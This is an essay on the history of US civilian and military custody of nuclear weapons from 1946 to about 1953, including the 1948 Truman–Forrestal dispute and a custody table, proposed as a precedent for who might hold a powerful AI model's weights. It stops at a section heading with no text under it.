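# Civilian and military custody of nuclear weapons as a precedent for control of AI

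## What does it mean to hold a nuclear weapon?

Custody of a nuclear weapon means physically possessing it and having the duty to guard it, account for it and keep it in working order. It does not include the right to order the weapon's use. In the United States, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had custody of the whole stockpile when it began work in January 1947. By 1961 the armed forces had nearly all of it, and the AEC's share was below 10 percent, according to a paper sent with Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), from a National Security Council aide to President Kennedy's national security adviser. Throughout this period, the authority to use the weapons came from the president. Pakistan, India and Israel have since divided custody and the authority to order use in other ways.

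### Four powers over one weapon

"Controlling" a nuclear weapon can refer to at least four powers: making it, holding it, having the right to order its use (called use authority), and being physically able to fire it. Firing it requires a complete weapon, a means of delivering it to the target, and people who know how to operate both.

The Nike Hercules was an anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. At sites manned by the National Guard, responsibility for the weapon was divided among four parties: the Atomic Energy Commission had made the warhead, a US custodial detachment held it, the right to order its use came from the president, and the Guard crew would have fired the missile. The Guard, the part-time soldiers of the American states, manned more than half of the country's active air defense units in January 1969. Its members could not have custody of the warheads because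 they were not employees of the Department of Defense, according to the Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The separate detachment at each site controlled access to the arming plug, a part that the crew needed before it could arm the warhead.

Use authority differs between countries. In the United States, it comes from the president alone. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an entry on the historical reference site The President and the Bomb, explains that other people may advise, the president may delegate the authority in advance, and it passes to a successor if the president is incapacitated. But nobody else's consent is necessary, and any use that does not trace back to the president is unauthorized. A state could instead give the decision to a committee, as the Soviet Union did with its Politburo, or require two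 officials to agree.

Nobody can use a weapon they cannot get hold of, so a president who keeps nuclear weapons out of military hands also keeps the military from using them without permission. But having custody of a weapon does not confer the right to use it. In later decades the American armed forces had custody of almost every weapon in the stockpile and still needed the president's authority to use them, given either at the time or in advance.

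Even the White House has confused custody of nuclear weapons with the authority to use them. In November 1950, during the Korean War, it issued a press statement saying that by law only the president could authorize use of the atomic bomb, but no such law existed. People usually cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the act's weapons provisions cover who makes the weapons and who has physical access to them, but not the decision to use them.

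The early argument over who should have the bombs also mixed up custody and use. On 15 July 1948 James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked President Harry Truman for another hearing on moving them to the armed forces. Truman replied that he meant to keep the decision on using the bomb for himself, and would not leave "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to pick the moment. Forrestal answered that the military did not intend to limit the president's freedom of action. He was worried about relying on an agency other than the user to keep the weapon in working order. The exchange appears in Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. Forrestal had asked about holding the bomb and Truman had answered about using it, but the answer was still relevant because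 keeping the bombs out of military hands would also prevent officers from using them on their own.

### The institutions, and what they meant by custody

Five bodies did most of the arguing. The AEC consisted of five full-time commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it owned the United States' fissile material and, with the president's yearly approval, made the country's bombs. The act also created the Military Liaison Committee, a group of army and navy representatives. The AEC had to consult them on all military applications, and they could take complaints through their departments up to the president. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which the secretaries of war and the navy founded in January 1947, was the joint military unit that learned to assemble bombs. It also guarded and serviced the bombs that the AEC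 legally held. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, drew up the war plans and stated how many bombs those plans required. Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, nine senators and nine representatives whom the AEC was legally required to keep fully informed.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) called this last task its "watchdog" function, and thought it had mattered most in the AEC's first years, when most of the work was secret. Relations among the others were awkward from the start. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, an official history of the Special Weapons Project and its successors, likens the AEC, the Liaison Committee and the Project to triplets joined at the hip who often headed in separate directions.

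In the last week of May 1948 the commissioners and the Liaison Committee met in New Mexico, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and at Sandia Base, where the military trained its bomb-assembly teams. They had come to discuss who should have custody, and on 26 and 27 May the Committee put to the AEC a definition of the word. It listed six responsibilities:

1. accounting for weapons and their components, both nuclear and non-nuclear;
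2. protecting them physically in storage;
3. inspecting them, both routinely and for operational readiness;
4. repairing components where necessary, as far as the custodian was able;
5. making weapons available to train combat personnel, through inspections, drills and maneuvers;
6. making weapons available for scientific study, so as to improve their design, storage or use.

Custody of nuclear weapons meant storing and repairing them, but not deciding whether to use them. Whichever body held the bombs also had to give other people access for training and scientific study. The AEC had to let bomber crews practice with any bombs it held, and the armed forces had to let scientists study any in their custody.

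Defining custody as a set of tasks also meant that the tasks could be divided between the armed forces and the AEC. Donald Carpenter, the civilian chairman of the Liaison Committee, left the New Mexico meeting thinking that the armed forces had shown they could do all of them except the research needed to improve the designs, and that the AEC could be given access to the bombs for that purpose.

The AEC had legal custody of the bombs, but in practice soldiers were soon doing most of the work. According to the Department of Defense history, eleven AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel at a permanent storage site code-named Baker around 1950. About 200 of the military personnel were guards, and another 154 made up two bomb-assembly teams. The soldiers inspected, maintained and modified the weapons under AEC supervision, and the other storage sites ran in much the same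 way. The AEC didn't have enough staff to do this work alone and had no plan to hire more.

### A bomb in two parts

The atomic bombs of the 1940s could be separated into two parts, which explains much of the history of their custody. The nuclear capsule was the removable core of plutonium or enriched uranium, the fissile material in which the chain reaction takes place. The non-nuclear assembly was the rest of the bomb, made up of the high explosives, the electrical firing system and the outer casing.

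Both parts were necessary because the capsule could not sustain a chain reaction unless the assembly compressed it, and the assembly without the capsule was only a large conventional explosive. As the bomb fell, air-pressure switches and small radars adapted from fighter aircraft sensed its height. At the chosen altitude, the firing system set off detonators placed around a sphere of high explosive. The sphere was made of shaped blocks, called lenses, that directed the blast inward and squeezed the core until it reached critical mass, the point at which a chain reaction can sustain itself. The detonators had to fire together, so the assembly teams checked them with a rotating-mirror camera.

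Assembling a Mark III, the type of bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki, took a trained team of 39 scientists more than two days. Civilian scientists had assembled and fired every atomic bomb exploded up to September 1946. That month, the scientists who had prepared the bombs for the tests at Bikini Atoll left the program. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the United States then could not assemble a weapon for six or eight months. "We were plain bluffing," recalled Colonel Gilbert Dorland, the officer in charge of the stockpile at Sandia. For part of that winter, the United States had bomb components in storage, a lawful custodian for them and a president who meant to decide on their use, but it could not assemble a bomb to fire.

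Because the capsule and the assembly were separate objects, they could have separate custodians. Wainstein considers this the key to how the custody dispute eventually ended, because it let officials settle the dispute one part at a time. After the Korean War broke out in the summer of 1950, Truman allowed the armed forces to store non-nuclear assemblies at overseas bases, while the AEC kept the matching capsules in the United States. By the end of July there were 89 assemblies in Britain. A complete Mark 4, the bomb then in service, weighed about five tons, nearly all of it in the assembly, so moving assemblies across an ocean in a crisis would have tied up transport aircraft that the military needed for other purposes. Aircraft could bring the capsules quickly once the president gave the order.

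Under this arrangement neither side could set off a nuclear explosion alone. The AEC had the capsules but no bombers or complete bombs. It could withhold the capsules, just as the custodial detachments at the Nike Hercules sites in 1969 could withhold an arming plug. The weakness was that the overseas assemblies were useless unless capsules were close by. The paper that accompanied Belk's memorandum gives this as the background to President Eisenhower's decision in June 1953 to hand over capsules in equal number. Later sealed-pit weapons had the core built in and could not be divided.

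Keeping the capsule an ocean away from the bomber guarded well against unauthorized use, but it slowed an authorized strike. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise, and measures that serve one goal tend to harm the other. In testimony to a Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) gave the example of letting lower commanders decide whether to use the weapons. This may defeat an enemy who plans to strike first, but it raises the risk that someone will fire without authority or in the confusion of battle.

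*Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a book that compares cyber weapons with earlier technologies, lists as a third demand that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary arms. This demand is separate from the "never" side of the dilemma, because soldiers can guard a weapon well against accident and theft, and a civilian with the authority to order a strike can order a disastrous one.

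### The question about AI

A militarily decisive AI, meaning one that would let its holder prevail over any rival that lacked one, would raise similar questions about who would hold it and who could order its use. The nearest thing to the bomb itself would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, given enough compute, meaning the chips and data centers needed to train and run such systems. The company that trained the model might keep both the weights and the compute, a civilian agency might take the weights, or the armed forces might run a copy on their own computers. Any of these could hold the system without having the right to order its use in a war.

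## Why did a civilian commission get the American bomb, and keep it in 1948?

The US Army built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, in the Manhattan Project. It still held the country's bombs in October 1945, when Congress began to debate who should control atomic energy in peacetime. In August 1946, Congress gave the bombs to a civilian commission, but the law allowed the president to transfer them to the armed forces whenever he chose. In July 1948, while Soviet forces were blockading Berlin, the secretary of defense asked President Truman to do so, but he refused.

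### The May-Johnson bill

The War Department was the first to have a bill ready. Kenneth Royall, a general in the department who was secretary of the army by 1948, wrote it with William Marbury, a private attorney. They worked with the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up in May 1945 to advise Truman on the bomb. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the bill, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

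The bill provided for a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run its affairs. The Department of Defense history notes that serving officers could sit on the commission and fill both full-time posts. The commission would have sole custody of raw materials, plants and technical information. Anyone who shared atomic information without permission would face a fine of up to $100,000 or up to five years in prison.

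Scientists disagreed about the bill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in favor, and so did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, civilians who had led American war research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. Much of the opposition came from the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

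The opponents had put up with army control of their research during the war but did not want it in peacetime. Time magazine reported that the bill seemed to them to reflect an army view of the atom as mainly a weapon. They feared that its secrecy penalties would keep young scientists out of the field and stop those already in it from sharing results with colleagues abroad. Petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge also complained that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the president or anyone else. Many scientists wanted an international agreement to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union. According to an Arms Control Association article, they thought other nations would join only if civilians were in charge in the United States.

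May allowed only one day of hearings, on 9 October. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and other Manhattan Project scientists called this an abuse and went to Washington to lobby. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The group won the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labor unions. May granted a second day of hearings. John Snyder, one of Truman's senior officials, then told the president that the bill neglected peaceful research, and Truman withdrew his support for it.

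Remembering May-Johnson as the military's bill, as people often do, is only partly fair. The President and the Bomb points out that the army helped draft the bill and endorsed it. But the bill allowed officers to hold the top posts without requiring it, and according to the National WWII Museum, civilians would normally have filled the two full-time ones. Even a proposal from the government's own advisers to reserve seats for officers gave them only four out of nine. Bush and Conant, who defended the bill, were civilians. Still, its critics had reason to worry, because a president could lawfully have put a general in charge of the whole enterprise, and in 1945 the obvious candidate was Groves.

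### The McMahon bill and the final act

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, whose members spent much of November and December 1945 learning the physics. On 20 December he introduced a rival bill. It called for five full-time civilian commissioners, who would control the production of fissionable material and hold the weapons. Groves objected to nearly all of it. He thought the bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role, and he expected more eminent people to serve as commissioners if the work were part-time. He also opposed civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive.

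The main concession to the armed forces was the Military Liaison Committee, created by an amendment from Senator Arthur Vandenberg. Vandenberg said it would not do to have "a single closed door to the military liaison or congressional committee." The committee gave officers a voice in the AEC's work but no vote. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on a blog about nuclear secrecy, dates both the amendment and a new secrecy clause, which it calls draconian, to April 1946. The scientists had fought a bill that threatened them with five years in prison, but the final act allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

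The House of Representatives went further and passed a version with one military member on the commission. Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept it and the House gave way. Some scientists still thought the bill gave the armed forces too much control. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for complete civilian control, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

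The act the US Congress passed was less purely civilian than its reputation suggests. The head of the AEC's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces, and an officer who took the job kept his commission. On custody, section 9 required the president to transfer to the AEC all fissionable material and "all atomic weapons and parts thereof," along with the plants, patents and contracts. But section 6 allowed him to reverse this. The president "from time to time may direct the Commission" to deliver weapons to the military for any use he thought national defense required. He needed no new law to do so, and the act set no limit on the number of weapons.

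The AEC got the bombs because it got the rest of the atomic program. Custody of finished bombs had been a small part of the argument. Groves cared about it, but the scientists were mostly fighting over research, secrecy and how the United States would look to other countries. In a 1948 law review article quoted in the Department of Defense history, Byron Miller wrote that many people had seen the issue as a plain choice between war and peace, and that only "a few historically-minded souls" had worried about keeping the armed forces answerable to the public.

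### The armed forces ask for the bombs

The military first asked for custody in December 1946, before the AEC had opened, when the War Department wanted to keep some bombs and fissionable material in military storage. The AEC put off the question. On 12 November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" if they were to be ready to use them. Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, was not persuaded. The military told him that it could not rely on bombs it had no experience of storing or maintaining, while the AEC cited that same inexperience as a reason to keep them.

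Wainstein and colleagues put the stockpile at only 13 weapons in 1947 and 56 in 1948, all in the AEC's custody. In February 1948 a study by the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, concluded that the agency should keep the bombs and reconsider in a year. The General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the AEC, agreed that there were sound technical reasons for this.

A year seemed too long after a Soviet-backed coup brought the Communist Party to power in Czechoslovakia that same month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to Forrestal that they could not be sure of using the bombs promptly or effectively unless they had custody of them. Forrestal had meanwhile reorganized the Liaison Committee and replaced its chairman, Brereton, with Donald Carpenter, a vice-president of the Remington Arms Company. Carpenter wanted the two sides to make a single recommendation to Truman.

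He hoped to get one from the meetings in New Mexico in the last week of May, where the Liaison Committee presented its definition of custody. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued for leaving the bombs with the AEC. The next day Major General Kenneth Nichols, the new head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, argued for moving them. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), describes how Carpenter then pushed too hard. He sent the commissioners a summary of the talks in a form that would let them simply agree to a transfer. They took this as an attempt to force a decision, and he had to withdraw the summary as the official minutes.

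On 4 June the General Advisory Committee suggested transferring part of the stockpile as a compromise, but neither side took it up. On 17 June Forrestal and the service chiefs agreed that the AEC was "engaging in dilatory tactics," and on the 18th Carpenter tried for almost two hours to find room for agreement with the commissioners, without success. Lilienthal and Forrestal met on 23 June. The following day Soviet forces cut the last ground link between Berlin and western Germany. Truman decided that the United States would stay in the city and sent B-29 bombers to Germany and England, but the atomic bombs remained in the United States.

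On 30 June Lilienthal and Forrestal agreed to send the president separate papers. That morning Clark Clifford, the White House counsel, had told Lilienthal, apparently without Forrestal's knowledge, that Truman had decided to keep custody civilian. Truman had told Clifford he would oppose moving the weapons "as long as I am in the White House," except by his own order when they were needed.

### The military's case

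In a memorandum he drafted for Carpenter in June, Nichols argued for a single chain of command. Authority, he wrote, should run "straight and clean" from the commander-in-chief down to the combat units, and it had to cover their weapons as well as their men. He warned that if two authorities shared a function, someone might fail to do something essential out of confusion rather than neglect. Forrestal's paper to Truman made the same point about a surprise attack.

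This is hard to fault as a general rule, but in the summer of 1948 the armed forces had no single chain of command. The Special Weapons Project answered separately to the chiefs of three services, and the air force and the navy were arguing over which of them would drop the bomb. Forrestal proposed a compromise on 19 July. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, rejected it in a memorandum on the 21st, the day both men went to the White House to ask for the stockpile. In August the services agreed that Nichols would report to the air force's chief of staff on emergency war plans for the time being. If Truman had agreed to the transfer in July, it would not have been clear which service was getting the bombs.

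The Berlin crisis gave urgency to the argument that military custody would be faster, but the AEC had a good answer. Lilienthal told Forrestal on 23 June that, in tests, a message from the president had taken no more than thirty minutes to reach Sandia Base. Royall, who was at the meeting, didn't seem to know that these emergency procedures existed. Assembling the bombs and launching the bombers would take much longer. Air force planners could count on only two bomb-assembly teams for the near future, and expected each to finish one bomb every 24 to 36 hours. General George Kenney, who led the Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, warned that it could take up to five days to get a single armed bomber into the air and up to thirty to mount an attack by a full group. Transferring custody would have shortened neither delay by much. Forrestal's paper also said the armed forces would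 need four months to get ready to take the bombs, so a transfer could not have helped in the Berlin crisis.

The Soviet Union also could not have launched a surprise atomic attack in 1948, because it did not test a bomb until August 1949. This part of the military's case was weak when Forrestal made it and became much stronger a few years later.

Forrestal's stronger argument was that military custody would let the armed forces store bombs close to where they would need them. *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein's (2025) book about Truman and the bomb, reports that Truman heard at a briefing in September 1948 that storage sites in Britain would save ten days in an emergency. Lilienthal had already admitted to Forrestal in June that the AEC could not keep custody of bombs at English bases. The agency, which had a handful of employees at each storage site, could guard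 a stockpile in the United States but was not equipped to send staff abroad with the bombers.

The remaining argument was that the user should hold the weapon. Nichols said that a bomb became reliable only when the men who would use it in battle had handled it, taken it apart, repaired it and put it together. Forrestal added that their experience would improve later designs. The argument had some merit. Lilienthal's notes of the July meeting record a complaint from the military side that crews could take out only bombs "without the hot stuff," meaning without the fissile core. But the AEC could keep custody and lend out bombs for training, as the Liaison Committee's own definition of custody required. Soldiers were also already doing much of the work at the storage sites, which General Robert Montague, the commander at Sandia, gave in May as a reason for the transfer, but which was equally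 a reason to think that the armed forces could learn to handle the weapons without it.

### The commission's case

When he spoke at Los Alamos, Bradbury based his argument on upkeep and deliberately avoided the question of civilians and soldiers. The AEC had just tested new designs in the Pacific, in the Sandstone series, and the first shot had yielded 37,000 tons of TNT equivalent, against about 20,000 for the Nagasaki bomb. The results had made virtually every component in the stockpile obsolete. Many of the weapons would have to go back to Sandia for rebuilding, so any transfer to the armed forces would be temporary. The people who inspected and tested bombs in storage also noticed what needed improving, and Bradbury doubted that even the best military technicians could do that. He said the bombs' readiness in a crisis depended on good procedures, not on whether the men wore uniforms.

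This argument was persuasive in May 1948, but not for long. The General Advisory Committee thought Nichols had underestimated the difficulties, but most of its members seemed to believe that the military could eventually learn to inspect and maintain the weapons. Wainstein and colleagues write that by the spring of 1950 nobody doubted the military's technical competence any longer. Carpenter's proposal to give the laboratory's scientists access to bombs in military hands would also have met much of Bradbury's concern.

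Lilienthal argued more broadly that the atomic bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it would have far-reaching diplomatic consequences, and that the 1946 act had set up a particular relationship between the bomb and the president. Both claims were reasonable, but neither is enough by itself to show that a separate agency should guard the stockpile. A president can keep the decision to use a weapon while the military has custody of it, as later presidents did.

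In July 1948 there was still no settled rule about who could order the use of atomic bombs. The day after Nagasaki, Truman had told the military to stop dropping them, and nobody had clarified the matter since. In a May memorandum to the National Security Council, Royall, the secretary of the army, had suggested that the Joint Chiefs might authorize their use themselves, or that the decision might be left to the president "or to some other agent of the government." While he treated the question as open, keeping the bombs out of the army's reach was a sensible precaution. This argument for civilian custody weakened that September, when a council paper, NSC-30, reserved the decision for the president.

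The principle of civilian control was harder to apply than Lilienthal made it sound. Forrestal was a civilian too, and the National Security Act of 1947 had put the armed forces under a secretary of defense who could not have been a regular officer on active duty in the previous ten years. People's opinions on custody did not follow their professions either. Ernest Lawrence, a civilian physicist, strongly favored military custody, while George Marshall, who had been the army's chief of staff during the war and was now secretary of state, reportedly opposed it. Lilienthal himself came away troubled from a briefing on the Sandstone tests in June because Bradbury and another scientist had shown an enthusiasm for bigger bombs that he would have expected from a bomber general. AEC custody did not guarantee that the people holding the bombs would be more reluctant to see them used, but it did ensure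 that they were not the people who flew the bombers, and that the president would have to give an order before the bomber crews could get the bombs.

### The meeting of 21 July

The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, from 4:00 to 4:15 p.m. There are two accounts from people who attended or were close to it. The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948) is a short, diary-like note, apparently from Forrestal's side. The National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948) contains the notes Lilienthal began dictating as soon as he got back to his office. Lilienthal's account is far more vivid, and he was pleased with how he had done, so it should be read with some care.

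He had insisted on bringing all the commissioners and on letting the military speak first, since the military wanted a change. Forrestal passed the job to Carpenter, who had never been to a presidential meeting before and read the long memorandum aloud. When Carpenter moved on to the supporting papers, Truman cut him off: "I can read."

Lilienthal then put aside his technical paper and said the real question was one of broad policy, which Truman had thought about more than any other living man. Truman laughed when Lilienthal said that for the AEC to instruct him would be "like trying to teach grandmother how to spin." Lilienthal added that the law already allowed the president to transfer weapons when he judged it necessary, and that the AEC could carry out such an order effectively.

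Symington spoke next and compared the bomb to manufactured goods that improve when salesmen hear customers' complaints. He also said he believed one scientist at Los Alamos was against using the bomb at all. By Lilienthal's account, Truman replied that he didn't think the country should use it either, unless it was absolutely necessary. Truman said the bomb was not a military weapon: "It is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people." Royall protested that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Lilienthal thought that if Truman had been wondering whether he could trust the military with the bomb, this performance could not have reassured him.

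The shorter note omits all of this. It summarizes each side's case in a few lines. According to the note, Truman replied that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep that responsibility. He reserved his decision.

### Why Truman refused

Two days later Truman told the cabinet that the AEC would keep custody of the bombs. He announced this publicly on 24 July, in a statement on the AEC's latest report to Congress. The text at the Truman Library (1948) lists four principles behind the 1946 act, the first being that a free society "places the civil authority above the military power." It describes custody of atomic weapons as one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities." Forrestal, who had not received an advance copy, was annoyed. The formal letter he received on 6 August gave four reasons: public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons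 research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the world situation. The second and third were Bradbury's arguments. The fourth could have supported either side, since Forrestal had cited it as a reason for the transfer.

Forrestal gave a different explanation in his diary, writing that Truman had told him privately that the decision rested on the politics of the coming election and that they could look at the question again afterward. There is no good reason to think Forrestal invented this, and Truman did face a difficult campaign that autumn. The election might well explain why Truman announced the decision so publicly, but it does not explain the decision itself very well, because he kept to it after winning in November. In April 1949, when Senator Millard Tydings recommended military custody, Truman told the General Advisory Committee that the matter would stay decided for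 as long as he had anything to do with it. He may have mentioned the election to Forrestal only to soften the refusal.

Distrust of the armed services probably played a part, although the evidence is indirect. On 25 May 1948, budget director James Webb watched Truman hand each of the Joint Chiefs a written reprimand because Forrestal could not make them follow the president's instructions. Webb told Lilienthal that it would be terrible to turn the bombs over to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services." Nobody recorded Truman saying the same, and Wainstein and colleagues say only that the services' feuding may well have affected Truman's attitude.

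Wellerstein gives more weight to Truman's horror of the bomb. He shows that Truman brought it up repeatedly in 1948, often when discussing military control. That spring Truman told the commissioners that he never wanted to use atomic bombs again, and when Lilienthal said that the AEC felt the same, he answered, "That's why I believe in a civilian Commission." Much of this evidence comes from the diary of Lilienthal, who was glad to hear it. But in September Truman told military leaders that, although he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, nobody should doubt that he would use the bomb if he had to.

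The best-supported motive is that Truman wanted to keep the decision to use the bomb in his own hands. He told Forrestal so on 15 July, in the remark about the dashing lieutenant-colonel, and the short note of the White House meeting on the 21st records it again. Clifford had heard much the same in June. Forrestal had nothing to gain by recording it, since it weakened the case for his own request. The motive also fits the horror that Wellerstein describes, since Truman's dread of another atomic attack gave him good reason to make sure that nobody else could start one.

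Forrestal raised the subject again on 16 September, and Truman put him off. Meanwhile the armed forces prepared in case the decision changed. On the day of the public statement, Carpenter drafted instructions to speed up the emergency handover of bombs. The three service chiefs directed the Special Weapons Project to train enough people to take over the whole stockpile "if and when" a president ordered it.

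## How did the armed forces come to hold most of the weapons by 1961?

In April 1949 Truman told his scientific advisers that custody of the atomic bomb would stay civilian for as long as he had anything to do with it. Two years later he gave the air force nine complete bombs. When his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about nine in ten of the country's nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, attributes the change to a long series of small decisions rather than a single one. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission went along with most of them and proposed some itself.

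### The count

Wainstein and colleagues give the number of weapons in each side's custody from 1947 to 1959. The percentages follow from their figures.

| Year | AEC | Armed forces | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
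| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The Department of Defense history's figures are for 30 June of each year, then the end of the fiscal year. They evidently exclude bombs without their nuclear capsules, since the armed forces already had some of those in June 1950. Wellerstein cites the scholar Peter Roman's figure of about 18,000 weapons in January 1961, 90 percent of them under military control. That would be about 16,200, nearly twice what the armed forces had held eighteen months earlier.

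Accounts differ for two of these years. Wellerstein writes that when Eisenhower took office in 1953, the AEC held all but "a few dozen" of about 1,000 bombs, while the table puts the military's holding at nine. Either way, the AEC held at least 95 percent. The gap is wider for 1959. According to the Department of Defense history, the weapons transferred by that year's decision made up about 82 percent of the stockpile, compared with 68 percent in the table. The higher figure may include weapons that the president had released but the services had not yet collected.

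The country built nuclear weapons so fast between 1953 and 1959 that the armed forces could come to hold more than the AEC even as the AEC's own stock more than tripled. The total stockpile grew by 11,144 weapons in those six years, and the military's holding grew by 8,328, about three-quarters of the increase.

### Assemblies in 1950, complete bombs in 1951

The first transfer relied on skills the armed forces had gained by doing the AEC's work at Baker and the other storage sites. By the spring of 1950, the Special Weapons Project had about 1,500 people trained for this work. In March, the AEC proposed giving the armed forces custody of the non-nuclear assemblies.

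On 14 June 1950, Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 assemblies for the Mark 4 bomb. North Korea invaded the South eleven days later, so the Korean War cannot explain the transfer. The Special Weapons Project wanted the assemblies for practice. To prove that they could put bombs together as fast as the war plans required, its teams had to do so for several days without a break, using bombs as they came out of storage.

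The war did lead to the next transfers, which put assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. In January 1952 Truman also allowed them at American air bases in French Morocco, and the United States did not tell the French. The services disagreed about the carriers. The air force reluctantly accepted the first shipment to a carrier, the *Coral Sea*, and opposed any more unless its own Strategic Air Command controlled the bombs.

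The matching capsules stayed with the AEC in the United States. The first exception came in April 1951. Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons, and he called the White House. Truman invited him over on the afternoon of 6 April, but had already decided to approve the request. The previous August, Truman had told a special committee of the National Security Council, which included the AEC's chairman and the secretaries of state and defense, to consider such transfers before he approved any more.

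The nine bombs went to Guam in late June. Truman gave custody of them to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, as his personal representative. Dean and the other commissioners believed that the AEC remained responsible for safeguarding nuclear material even when the military had it. Dean left the meeting with the impression that Truman would at least consult the AEC and the State Department before using the weapons.

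In March 1951 Dean told the Military Liaison Committee that AEC custody was an empty concept because the military was already doing so much of the work, and that the remaining task was to divide the responsibilities sensibly. In April the AEC and the Liaison Committee jointly proposed giving the armed forces enough capsules to match the assemblies they already held. The Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as "untimely."

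The refusal was odd because the Joint Chiefs had asked for the whole stockpile in 1948, and in the same month as the refusal they got nine complete bombs at their own request. Neither Wainstein and colleagues nor the Department of Defense history can explain it. One possible reason is rivalry between the services. Matching capsules to assemblies would have put complete bombs on the navy's carriers, where the air force did not want even the assemblies. When the navy proposed sending capsules overseas in January 1952, the Joint Chiefs argued about it until October.

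### The "Agreed Concepts" of 1952

In December 1951 the Joint Chiefs changed their position. They told the secretary of defense that divided responsibility for the stockpile was against the national interest, and that the services should have enough bombs of their own to be ready for war. Lilienthal had opposed a similar request in 1948, but this time the AEC did not resist. In a memorandum the following May, Dean (1952) wrote that the AEC was prepared "at any time" to work out a plan with the Joint Chiefs for a reservoir of additional weapons in military custody, if the president approved.

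Truman referred the matter to the special committee. The result was a short paper that the State Department, the Department of Defense and the AEC all accepted, and that Truman approved on 10 September 1952. On custody, it gave the Department of Defense:

- all atomic weapons stored outside the continental United States;
- as many weapons inside it as might be needed "to assure operational flexibility and military readiness."

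The AEC would keep the remainder. The armed forces would guard every storage site, including the AEC's, and would let the AEC examine the weapons they held. *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) also divided decisions about production. The Department of Defense would state its requirements, the AEC would propose schedules and goals, and the president would settle the program between them (The President and the Bomb). The president also wanted the special committee's advice before deploying or using weapons, which gave the AEC's chairman a chance to advise him on both (Foreign Relations of the United States).

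This was the most important of Truman's concessions, although it moved no weapons by itself. Under the 1946 act the AEC held everything unless the president ordered otherwise, but now it was to hold only what the military did not need, and the paper set no limit on that need. The Joint Chiefs drew up the war plans, so they were well placed to say how many weapons readiness required. Arms Control Today (2025) credits Eisenhower with moving most of the weapons to the military. The table supports this, but he was applying a principle that Truman had already accepted.

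The Department of Defense immediately tried to go further. An internal study of the position at the end of September argued that the stockpile would soon be so large that storing it would be "big business" and require clear lines of responsibility. The secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs proposed an executive order transferring the whole stockpile. After consulting the secretary of state and Dean, the secretary of defense decided the transfer was inadvisable for the time being and dropped the proposal. In June 1953 the military still held the same nine complete weapons that Truman had released two years before.

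### Eisenhower sends the capsules out

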